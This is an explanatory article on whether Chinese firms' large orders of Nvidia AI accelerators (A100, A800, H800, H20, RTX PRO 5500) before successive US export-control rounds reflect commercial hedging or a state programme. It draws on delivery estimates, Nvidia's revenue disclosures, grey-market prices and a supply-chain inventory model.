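# Chinese stockpiling of advanced AI chips before US export controls, and what it reveals about intent

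## What are the chips, the controls and the two readings of early buying?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China. It has revised the restrictions several times, and the industry often expected the changes. Before several of these revisions, Chinese technology companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Press accounts usually call this stockpiling, which strictly means buying more chips than are currently needed in order to have them later. But some of the chips ordered early may have been put to use immediately.

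Observers disagree about whether the companies were protecting their own business against a cutoff or the Chinese government was gathering chips for a purpose of its own. To weigh these two readings, it helps to know what the chips do and which ones Chinese companies could legally buy at each point.

### The chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's A100, H100, H20 and H200, and the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei. Nvidia's accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many of the small multiplications involved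 at the same time. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits dedicated to multiplying grids. Each could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. Later versions handle larger grids and numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but it takes half the memory, the chip processes about twice as many per second, and many AI calculations tolerate the lost precision.

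To train a model, a developer passes an enormous amount of text or other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, a little at a time. A training run that needs ten million hours of H100 time would take a single H100 more than 1,100 years, while 10,000 of them, wired together and never idle, would finish in about six weeks. The chips must constantly exchange results, so a slow link between them leaves fast processors idle.

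Running a finished model takes far less computing per answer than training it, but a company with a popular service has to answer millions of people every day. Memory is often the limit, because the chip has to read the model's internal numbers from memory again for each word or fragment of a word it produces. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the computing that large models demand doubles every six to ten months. Developers make up the difference mostly by installing more chips.

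Chip models differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit arithmetic speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion. Each H20 is thus about 0.15 H100e, and a million H20s are about 150,000 H100e.

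The unit is biased because it measures only arithmetic, and the H20 reads from its memory faster than the H100 does, at about 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. A million H20s are therefore more useful than 150,000 H100s for running models, though the conversion is fairer for training.

H100e figures also don't measure whether the chips are in use. Press reports often confuse the numbers of chips ordered, delivered and in use. Orders may lapse when new rules come in, and delivered chips may sit in a warehouse until a building or power connection is ready. Even among installed chips, utilisation (the share doing work at a given moment) can be low.

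### The controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. It usually controls exports by requiring a licence and stating how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter can apply but should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open.

BIS mostly defines the controlled chips by measured performance, and this has shaped what Chinese companies could buy. The first rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. The A100 and H100 met both tests, and the US government had already told Nvidia in August that it needed licences to sell them to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI but had slower links. The slower links made these chips export-compliant,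 meaning that they could be sold to China without breaching the US rules at the time.

A year later BIS closed that route. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 times 8), and so does an H800, because its slower links do not affect TPP. The main threshold was 4,800, with lower ones for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. An A800, at roughly 5,000, was just above the main threshold. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370.

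The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025. MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025), drawing on Nvidia's filing, reports that the government told the company on 9 April that the chip would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government imposed this round by notifying chipmakers directly, without a rule in the Federal Register, so these dates rest on Nvidia's disclosure. The notice to Nvidia also changed the criteria again, covering any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its link speed, the two respects in which the H20 was still strong. In August 2025 the government began granting licences for some H20 sales.

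The United States then loosened the controls. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities to China and Macau* (2026), an article in a legal journal, dates President Trump's announcement that Nvidia could ship the H200 to 8 December 2025. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export, which brings them into the United States and exposes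 them to a 25 percent tariff.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap that the controls create from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Their estimate reflects what BIS may permit. The first H200 licences, for small quantities, followed in February 2026, but Nvidia had earned no revenue from them by late spring.

The most recent round of controls concerns third countries. A Chinese company can get computing power without importing chips by renting time on them in a data centre abroad, an arrangement known as remote access. In a press release dated 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against using such arrangements to get around the controls. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect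 on publication on 19 November.

The rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which legally sold chips are redirected to a buyer or country the rules forbid. Exporters anywhere also need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered customers with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. That is a small fraction of the ten-thousand-chip cluster in the training example above.

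US export controls covered Chinese companies' own purchases abroad well before this. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, and that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, a January 2025 plan to license chips worldwide, matters little to the chronology because the Trump administration declined to enforce it and the November 2026 rule repealed most of it.

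| Date | Measure | Nvidia chips affected, with H100e per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases the first rule; publication follows on 13 October | A100 (0.32), H100 (1) | BIS |
| 25 October 2023 | BIS publishes the revised rule, effective 17 November | A800 (0.32), H800 (1) | BIS |
| 9 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia of a licence requirement, and on 14 April makes it indefinite | H20 (0.15) | MLex |
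| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that sales may go ahead | H200 (1) | *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review | H200 (1) and weaker chips | BIS |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule on five further countries and remote access, effective 19 November | All chips above the BIS thresholds | Morrison Foerster |

### The two readings

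Commercial hedging means a firm stockpiles to protect its own business against a cutoff or a price rise. If a cloud company expects to lose access to the H20 next spring and knows its customers will still want computing power the year after, it has an ordinary reason to buy now without being told to.

A state programme is acquisition directed by the government for its own purpose. The phrase covers three rather different things, and much of the public argument runs them together:

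- **Military AI.** The chips go to the People's Liberation Army, its research institutes or its contractors, for work on weapons, intelligence or planning.
- **A centrally run effort to build frontier AI.** The government concentrates chips, perhaps taken from several companies, in order to train models as capable as any in the world under its own direction.
- **A national reserve against conflict.** The government has chips set aside so that the country can keep going if a war or a blockade ends the supply. Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan for most of its advanced chips, so a war there would threaten everyone's supply, export rules or no export rules.

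A military programme might need only a few thousand chips, and its planners would want them hidden. A reserve would be large, and many of its chips might sit idle. A frontier effort would need a very large number of chips running at one site, or at a few sites joined by fast connections. Evidence for one purpose is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others.

China's self-reliance policy, which aims to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones, is state-directed but openly declared. It can also work against stockpiling, since a government that wants its companies to use Huawei's chips has a reason to discourage them from buying Nvidia's. Signs that Beijing is steering the chip market therefore do not by themselves support the idea of a hidden programme. It also matters whether Beijing is steering companies towards foreign chips or away from them, and why.

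Both readings can also be true, of different buyers or even of the same chips at different times. Suppose a cloud company buys ten thousand accelerators for its commercial customers and two years later rents some of them to a military institute. Or the government might play no part in a private company's purchase but requisition the chips in a crisis. In both cases the chips add to what the state can do without revealing what anyone intended when ordering them.

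### Why the purpose matters

Outsiders cannot tell what the chips are used for just by looking. AI has no inspectorate comparable to the one that visits nuclear sites, and a hall of servers training a military model looks much like one training a shopping assistant. Governments therefore rely on circumstantial signs, such as purchases, procurement notices, electricity use and the timing of orders. Inferring the purpose of early buying from such signs is harder than it looks.

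The January 2026 licensing conditions are meant to collect some of this information. An applicant must certify that the transaction does not breach the controls on military users and uses, and that the recipient will screen its own customers. The applicant must also certify who the remote users in China and several other countries will be. BIS may check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but they are still declarations by the seller. They cover only chips sold under the new licences, not the H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought earlier, when no licence was required.

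A buyer's intent can't be inferred from the chips, since a bank, a hospital or a missile designer can use the same H100. US policy starts from that fact. BIS justified the 2022 controls by citing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and mass surveillance, and said China wants the chips for AI that will help it in "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". MLex reports that the government gave Nvidia a narrower reason for restricting the H20, the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government can restrict exports because of such a risk without finding that the companies ordering the chips had military aims, so the controls are weak evidence that they did.

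If Washington mistakes hedging for a military build-up and tightens the rules, every Chinese firm will have a better reason to buy ahead of the next round of controls. The opposite mistake may lead Washington to license the hardware for a military build-up.

The motive for buying early hardly matters for one narrow purpose, deciding when a rule should take effect. Some companies had asked BIS for longer notice before new controls began. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given users in China time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. It did not distinguish between private and state users, and didn't need to, because a stockpile weakens a control whoever owns it. BIS still gave about 30 days' warning for most provisions of the 2023 rule.

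## What did Chinese firms buy before each round of controls?

Chinese firms placed two very large sets of orders shortly before new controls, one for Nvidia's A800 and related chips in 2023 and one for its H20 in early 2025. Both times, the US government restricted the chips before Nvidia had delivered most of them. In autumn 2026, Chinese firms placed even larger orders for a workstation card that the controls did not cover.

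Nearly every figure for orders comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Figures for deliveries are more reliable because Nvidia, as a listed company, must publish its sales. It does not publish how many chips of each type it ships to China, so analysts estimate those numbers from its revenue. Neither kind of figure shows how many chips are in use.

### A100s before October 2022

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and for two years it needed no special licence to sell the chip in China. Chinese customers bought roughly 198,000 of them, according to the ChinaTalk article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The figure is based on data from the research group Epoch AI. It is one of the article's least certain estimates of legal purchases, because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide and the analysts had to estimate China's share. The later export-compliant chips are easier to count because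 Nvidia designed them specifically for China.

There is little sign that Chinese firms rushed to buy chips in this period, and they hardly had time to. The US government's August 2022 letter to Nvidia required licences immediately, weeks before BIS published its rule. Nvidia told investors that the letter put about $400 million of that quarter's sales to China at risk, less than a tenth of its H20 sales in ten weeks of early 2025.

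The best-known buyer from these years is High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative trading firm that founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a 2024 paper by its engineers, describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, which would be about 5 percent of the national total. High-Flyer began building the cluster in 2021, more than a year before Washington restricted the chip. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that the main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. The firm also used machine learning in its trading, so it had a commercial use for at least some of the chips. DeepSeek later ran preparatory experiments on A100s for R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025.

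This account comes from the firm itself, and neither High-Flyer nor DeepSeek is listed, so neither has to publish its purchases. If the account is right, the usual description of these A100s as a stockpile is misleading, because High-Flyer used them in a working cluster and bought them before there was a specific ban to anticipate. Their later scarcity may have made the purchase look more far-sighted than it was.

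### A800s and H800s in 2023

Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022, at almost the same time as OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the H800 followed a few months later. China's large internet companies were soon building rival chatbots and needed chips to train them. From June 2023 they also had a reason to hurry, because American newspapers were reporting that the US government might restrict the A800.

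In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. The newspaper cited unnamed people close to Nvidia.

The October 2023 rule stopped most of the second batch. BIS had allowed about 30 days before the rule took effect, but Nvidia said in a securities filing that the government told it on 23 October to apply the requirements to its data-centre chips immediately. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and had been trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early. The newspaper put the 2024 orders now in doubt at more than $5 billion. That exceeds the $4 billion reported in August, so either the firms had ordered more since then or the sources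 were counting differently.

Delivery estimates agree fairly well with these accounts. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year between the two rules. The A800 total is large enough to include the 100,000 due in 2023. Press coverage in August focused on the A800, but an H800 does about three times as much arithmetic, and H800s made up three quarters of the computing power Nvidia delivered that year.

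Some of the H800s were used. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 of them, according to its technical report. That is less than 2 percent of the estimated deliveries, so a firm could produce one of the most discussed models of the period with a small fraction of the chips China had bought.

### H20s in early 2025

The best-documented rush took place in early 2025. Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s between January and March, according to The Information, an American technology news site that cited two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. It described the orders as coming ahead of a potential US ban. They were worth nearly as much as Nvidia's sales of all products in China over the previous twelve months, which the site put at $17 billion.

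The Japanese outlet Nikkei Asia reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered $12 billion of H20s, about a million chips, according to TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology. That is less than The Information's $16 billion, but both totals may be right, since The Information's covers an unspecified group of companies and Nikkei's covers three. Nikkei's numbers imply a price of about $12,000 a chip, at which $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million.

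A million H20s was a little less than a year's supply. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million before the April 2025 restriction, when the chip had been on sale for somewhat more than a year.

TechNode writes that the three firms "reportedly secured" the million chips, but also that several billion dollars' worth had arrived and that it was unclear whether the rest had. In its results for the quarter from 27 January to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the licence requirement and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. At $12,000 a chip, $4.6 billion is about 380,000 H20s. Nvidia may have filled some of the January orders before the quarter began, but it can't have delivered close to a million chips from this round of buying.

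Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and components that it no longer expected to sell. On the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, tied the charge to orders received before 9 April and said the government had allowed no grace period for selling the existing stock. The charge shows that Nvidia had taken the orders seriously enough to build chips and commit to suppliers, which a company would not usually do for orders that customers might drop the next week.

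Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, according to *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. With the $4.6 billion sold and the $2.5 billion unshipped, that makes $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion that The Information's sources had given. The match is rough because the $8 billion was a forecast and may include orders that customers had not yet placed, but it makes the sources' figure believable and suggests that Chinese buyers received only about 30 percent of what they had ordered.

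The Standard attributes the $4.6 billion to customers who "stockpiled the chips before the curbs set in", but the figure covers every H20 that Nvidia sold in those ten weeks, including chips that cloud companies may have installed as soon as they arrived.

Nvidia's legal sales of AI accelerators to China never recovered. Even after the US government began licensing some H20s and then H200s, Nvidia assumed in its results for early 2026 that it would earn nothing from data-centre computing products in China the next quarter.

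### Workstation cards in autumn 2026

Unable to get data-centre chips, Chinese companies turned to cards that Nvidia makes for gamers and for professional users such as designers. They bought more than a million in a year to fill gaps in their computing power, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (Tom's Hardware, 13 October 2026). The report relies on industry insiders. Its figure is for purchases, while the larger figures that followed a week later are for orders.

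The later figures are for the RTX PRO 5500, a new workstation card weak enough to comply with export controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, for a total of over $35 billion, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million, about three times the estimated number of data-centre accelerators that Nvidia legally delivered to China from 2020 to April 2025.

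One of three anonymous sources told Reuters that Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, and another said that Nvidia had told its partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. A Bloomberg report two weeks later was more pessimistic about the near term. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), which summarised the report, says the Chinese buyers expected about 1 percent of their six million cards within four months. One large buyer projected internally that deliveries could reach 700,000 by the end of 2027.

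None of these orders had produced commercial deliveries when Reuters reported them. Nvidia scheduled early samples for December and commercial shipments from the first quarter of 2027, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). The gap between orders and likely deliveries is so wide that the order total is almost useless as a measure of what China will receive. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need.

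The eventual deliveries could still matter. A card below the main US threshold of 4,800 TPP provides at most about 0.3 H100e, so 700,000 cards would add at most about 210,000 H100e, slightly less than the total from all the H20s that China bought before April 2025. The cards are also less suitable for large training clusters than data-centre chips, and Reuters' sources said that the companies wanted them mainly for inference, which means running finished models.

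One buyer, the Shenzhen-listed company Tansun Technology, announced on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, according to Kwon's (2026) article for a South Korean news site, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. At the reported price, they would cost about $230 million. The company warned its shareholders that shortages and foreign technology restrictions might delay or reduce the delivery. The announcement confirms that real contracts back some of the demand, though it covers well under 1 percent of the reported orders.

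A year earlier, few Chinese firms had wanted a similar card, the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia had cut down to meet the US rules. Stan attributes this to their hope that Washington would soon allow something better, while Kwon writes that they thought the card too expensive for its performance. The two explanations are compatible, because buyers who expect a better card soon are less willing to pay for a mediocre one. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX 6000D, and the card's price in China has doubled.

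Reuters' sources said that by autumn 2026 the hope of better chips had faded and computing power remained scarce. They did not attribute the largest Chinese orders on record to an expected ban on the RTX PRO 5500. Those orders may therefore have been a response more to the shortage that existing controls had helped create than to the next round of controls.

### Rented capacity abroad in November 2026

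In the next rush, a few weeks later, companies tried to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They wanted Nvidia-powered capacity in data centres outside China before Washington restricted such arrangements, as The Business Times of Singapore reported on 12 November 2026 in *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal*.

Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, and similar firms used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Chinese companies feared that Washington would close off remote access.

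According to three anonymous informants, a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity abroad. Some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it, and smaller AI developers were considering doing the same. The informants did not name the cloud provider, and the article gives no quantities or confirmed bookings. "Rush" fairly describes the mood, but the activity may have produced very little additional computing power.

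The companies had judged the danger correctly. BIS filed its remote-access rule on 16 November, four days after the article appeared. Companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Because BIS may refuse a licence, the 90 days did not give Chinese customers a second chance to rush purchases.

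TechSpot reports that in the week before the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and others had been pressing for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports. Any company that followed the news could have drawn the same conclusion as the cloud provider without inside knowledge.

### How many chips arrived

According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese firms had legally bought about 1.9 million Nvidia data-centre accelerators by April 2025. The breakdown below is rounded to the nearest thousand.

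| Chip | Period of sale | Estimated deliveries | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Total | | 1,931,000 | 441,000 |

AMD chips add about 22,000 H100e, bringing the total to just over 460,000. ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000, with most of the uncertainty coming from the A100s.

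H20s make up more than three quarters of the chips but only half of the computing power. H800s, all acquired within a single year, make up 6 percent of the chips and about a quarter of the computing power.

Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check on the H20 figure. At $12,000 each, 1.5 million chips would have cost about $18 billion. Nvidia's total sales in China for the year to January 2025, plus its H20 sales up to 9 April, come to $21.6 billion. The estimate fits within that total, but it leaves less than $4 billion for everything else Nvidia sold in China that year, including gaming cards. Either the average price was lower than $12,000 or there were somewhat fewer than 1.5 million H20s.

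The table excludes the million or more gaming and workstation cards, any H20s sold under licence after August 2025, H200s on order, smuggled chips, and computing capacity rented abroad.

### A coming ban or rising demand?

In 2023 and 2025, Chinese companies placed very large orders when they had good reason to expect a restriction. In November 2026, three informants said that fear of new rules was the motive. The controls very likely affected the timing of purchases. It is much harder to say how much they added to the total, because demand for AI computing was growing quickly throughout.

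Nvidia's accounts allow a rough test for early 2025, which does not clearly show that the threat of controls made Chinese firms buy unusually fast. If it had, Nvidia's sales to them should have grown faster than its sales elsewhere. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the 72 days before 9 April, a rate of about $5.8 billion a quarter. Its sales in China over the previous year averaged about $4.3 billion a quarter for all products, so they had risen by at least 37 percent. Its worldwide revenue in the same quarter was about 35 percent above its average for the previous year, and most of its customers worldwide faced no ban.

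This comparison understates the growth in China because it compares sales of H20s alone with Nvidia's total earlier sales there. Nvidia may also have been unable to make the chips faster. Orders grew far more than sales, and the threat of a ban probably explains part of the difference. Still, the number of chips that reached China in those weeks is not by itself evidence of a buying spree.

Chinese companies also had a commercial reason to order H20s that winter. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025, and Chinese cloud companies hurried to offer it. The H20's fast memory suited running the model. In February, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that the popularity of DeepSeek's models was driving a jump in H20 orders. The Information linked largely the same orders, placed in the same three months, to a potential ban, and a company could easily have had both reasons.

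The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if Washington had threatened to restrict the H20 and then left it alone. If firms had only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway, their orders should have fallen in the following months. Continued high orders would have pointed to growing demand. This comparison isn't possible for 2023 or 2025 because the restrictions took effect and prevented the later sales.

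The RTX PRO 5500 orders are the closest available comparison with buying before a ban, since no ban on the card appeared imminent. Even counting only the three biggest buyers, they were worth more than twice as much as the H20 orders of early 2025. Rationing inflated them, so they can't be taken at face value. But they show that Chinese companies will place enormous orders without a deadline, which weakens any argument that a large order is a sign of planning for a ban.

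The purchase dates are also weak evidence of who decided to buy. A cloud company worried about its customers and a ministry that wanted a national reserve would both have ordered H20s in early 2025, because both could read the same news about planned US controls.

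## How much would a firm buy simply to protect itself?

A company deciding whether to buy chips ahead of a ban can weigh the cost of holding a chip it won't need for a while against the higher price it may have to pay later. On plausible assumptions, this trade-off alone could explain orders as large as the $16 billion of H20s that Chinese companies reportedly placed in early 2025.

### When buying early pays

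Suppose a company will need another chip in a year and can buy it now for $12,000. Let p be the probability that Washington bans its export before then. If the ban comes, buying early saves the company b by avoiding the higher price that follows. If it doesn't, buying early costs the company h, because its money was tied up in a chip that sat idle and lost value as newer ones came out. Buying early pays on average when the expected saving, p·b, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − p)·h, which happens when p is above h/(b + h).

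A reasonable guess for h is $2,400, a fifth of the price. The threshold then depends on how much a ban raises prices. The last column of the table shows the effect of doubling this holding cost.

| Price after a ban | Saving (b) | Threshold if h is $2,400 | Threshold if h is $4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 (up by half) | $6,000 | 29% | 44% |
| $24,000 (doubled) | $12,000 | 17% | 29% |
| $36,000 (tripled) | $24,000 | 9% | 17% |

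These figures count the whole price rise as a saving. If the company bears the $2,400 whether or not a ban comes, the thresholds in the third column rise to 40, 20 and 10 percent. Even then, a company that expects prices to double should buy a year ahead if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 20 percent. By early 2025 Washington had already cut off Nvidia's best chips for China twice, in 2022 and 2023, so a Chinese buyer would have had to be unusually confident to put the chance of a third cutoff below 20 percent.

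The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much to buy. Chips that a company can install at once cost it little to hold, and it would want those anyway. Each further month of waiting adds to h, until the next chip is no longer worth buying. If a year of waiting costs $2,400 and a ban would double prices, a company that puts the chance of a ban at 10 percent should buy six or seven months' needs in advance. At 25 percent, it should buy 15 to 20 months' needs. (The lower figures assume that it bears the holding cost in either case.)

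The $16 billion of orders amounted to roughly a year's supply of H20s, or less if demand was growing. A firm could order that much for purely business reasons, even without thinking a ban was likely. The calculation weakens the argument that the orders were too large to be commercial, though it can't show that self-protection was the motive.

Economists who study inventories would also expect the purchases to come in bursts. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analyses a shop whose supplier switches unpredictably between a low and a high price. In the paper's example, the shop's best policy is to stock up to 100 units when the price is low and only 30 when it is high. It therefore places one large order and then none for several periods, even though its customers' demand follows the same pattern throughout. A Chinese cloud company that expects a ban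 is in a similar position to the shop when the price is low.

### What grey-market prices add

The biggest unknown in the calculation is b. Prices on China's grey market, where dealers sell chips outside Nvidia's authorised channels, give some idea of it.

In July 2023, after American newspapers reported that Washington might restrict the A800, a dealer was asking small buyers at least 110,000 yuan (about $15,000) per chip. The dealer said that prices had risen by 20 to 30 percent in about a week and that nobody wanted to sell, according to TMTPost's *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2023). By late July, distributors were reportedly charging 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for A800s and H800s, and sometimes 500,000. The later prices cover two chips of very different speed, so they may exaggerate the rise for the A800. But prices had risen three months before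 BIS published its rule, so a company that waited for the rule would have missed part of the saving from buying early.

More recent price increases are larger. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. The figure comes from one anonymous person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. In the table, a tripling in price lowers the threshold to 9 percent.

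That comparison is loose, because US rules already barred the H200 from China a year earlier, so the tripling reflects a worsening shortage rather than a new ban. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) also points out that the higher price was an asking price, with no confirmed sale. The same article cites a university's procurement result from 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan, well short of 6 million, though a server also contains processors, memory and networking equipment.

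The threefold rise implies that a server cost about 2 million yuan a year earlier, or 250,000 yuan per chip including its share of the other equipment. The university's price is about 75 percent higher, and a rise of that size would put the threshold at 21 percent. That is still low enough to justify early buying by a company that takes the threat of a ban seriously.

Servers with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, have become even more expensive. US rules have never allowed Nvidia to sell its B300 in China. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the Financial Times' interviews with Chinese dealers, reports that the price of a B300 server more than doubled from 4 million yuan in the six months to June 2026. Reuters' source said Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan by the end of October. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly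 for sale in China* (2026) reports that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server in late November, five to six times the US price. Part of the markup presumably covers the risks of smuggling, which a company avoids by stocking up legally before a ban.

Even old chips have gained value. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers containing five-year-old A100s tripled in price to as much as $82,000. A company that stored A100s before the 2022 ban would have done well. This is again the price of a banned chip, so it bears on b more than on h, the cost of holding a chip when no ban comes. The RTX 6000D is a better guide to h because Chinese companies could buy it legally. Its price doubled after Nvidia discontinued it. When a chip gains value in storage without a ban, h is negative, and buying early pays however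 unlikely a ban is.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out some of the choices buyers have, such as selling chips they turn out not to need, which limits the loss from buying too many. After BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, sellers offered thousands of B300s intended for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). But companies that misjudge the same rule will all want to sell at once. Data centres in Asia were also trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices dipped.

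The formula omits the value of waiting, since Washington may also loosen the rules, as it did with the H200. A company that had stockpiled RTX 6000Ds would then have had reason to regret buying them, at least until it became clear how few H200s would arrive.

The saving also differs between buyers. A company that can switch to Huawei's chips or rent capacity abroad loses less from a ban than grey-market prices suggest, while one that would have to turn customers away may lose far more than the price difference. The saving depends on other buyers too, because if all companies stock up, a ban causes less of a shortage at first and prices rise less.

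Finally, a company can order chips well before it has to store them. In August 2023, experts told the Chinese outlet Yicai that new export controls generally did not affect confirmed orders, as Qian (2023) reports in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*. If that had been right, a company could have protected its supply by ordering chips for delivery in 2024, without a year of holding costs. That would also explain why four fifths of the $5 billion that the four internet companies reportedly ordered that summer was for the following year. The October rule then stopped most of those deliveries.

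### Ordering more than the buyer wants

Lee and colleagues also modelled how buyers behave when they expect the seller to ration. The model has one manufacturer and several identical shops, which place their orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If orders exceed output, the manufacturer divides the goods in proportion to what each shop ordered, so a shop that placed 10 percent of the orders receives 10 percent of the goods. Each shop chooses the order that minimises its expected costs from running short or having goods left over, given what the other shops order. In equilibrium, when every shop is doing this, each orders more than it would if supply were unlimited.

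Suppose ten shops each want 100 units and the manufacturer has 500, which it divides in proportion to orders. If all of them ask for 100, each gets 50. If nine ask for 200 and the tenth still asks for 100, the tenth gets only 26. Once all ten ask for 200, each gets 50 again, but total orders have doubled to 2,000 without anyone wanting or receiving an extra unit.

In the model, shops limit their orders because they don't know how much the manufacturer will produce. If it produces plenty, a shop that exaggerated its needs receives everything it ordered and has to pay for it. Generous cancellation terms weaken this restraint. Lee and colleagues conclude that order data in such a market may have "little or even negative informational value" to the manufacturer. An analyst who uses Chinese orders to measure Chinese plans faces the same problem.

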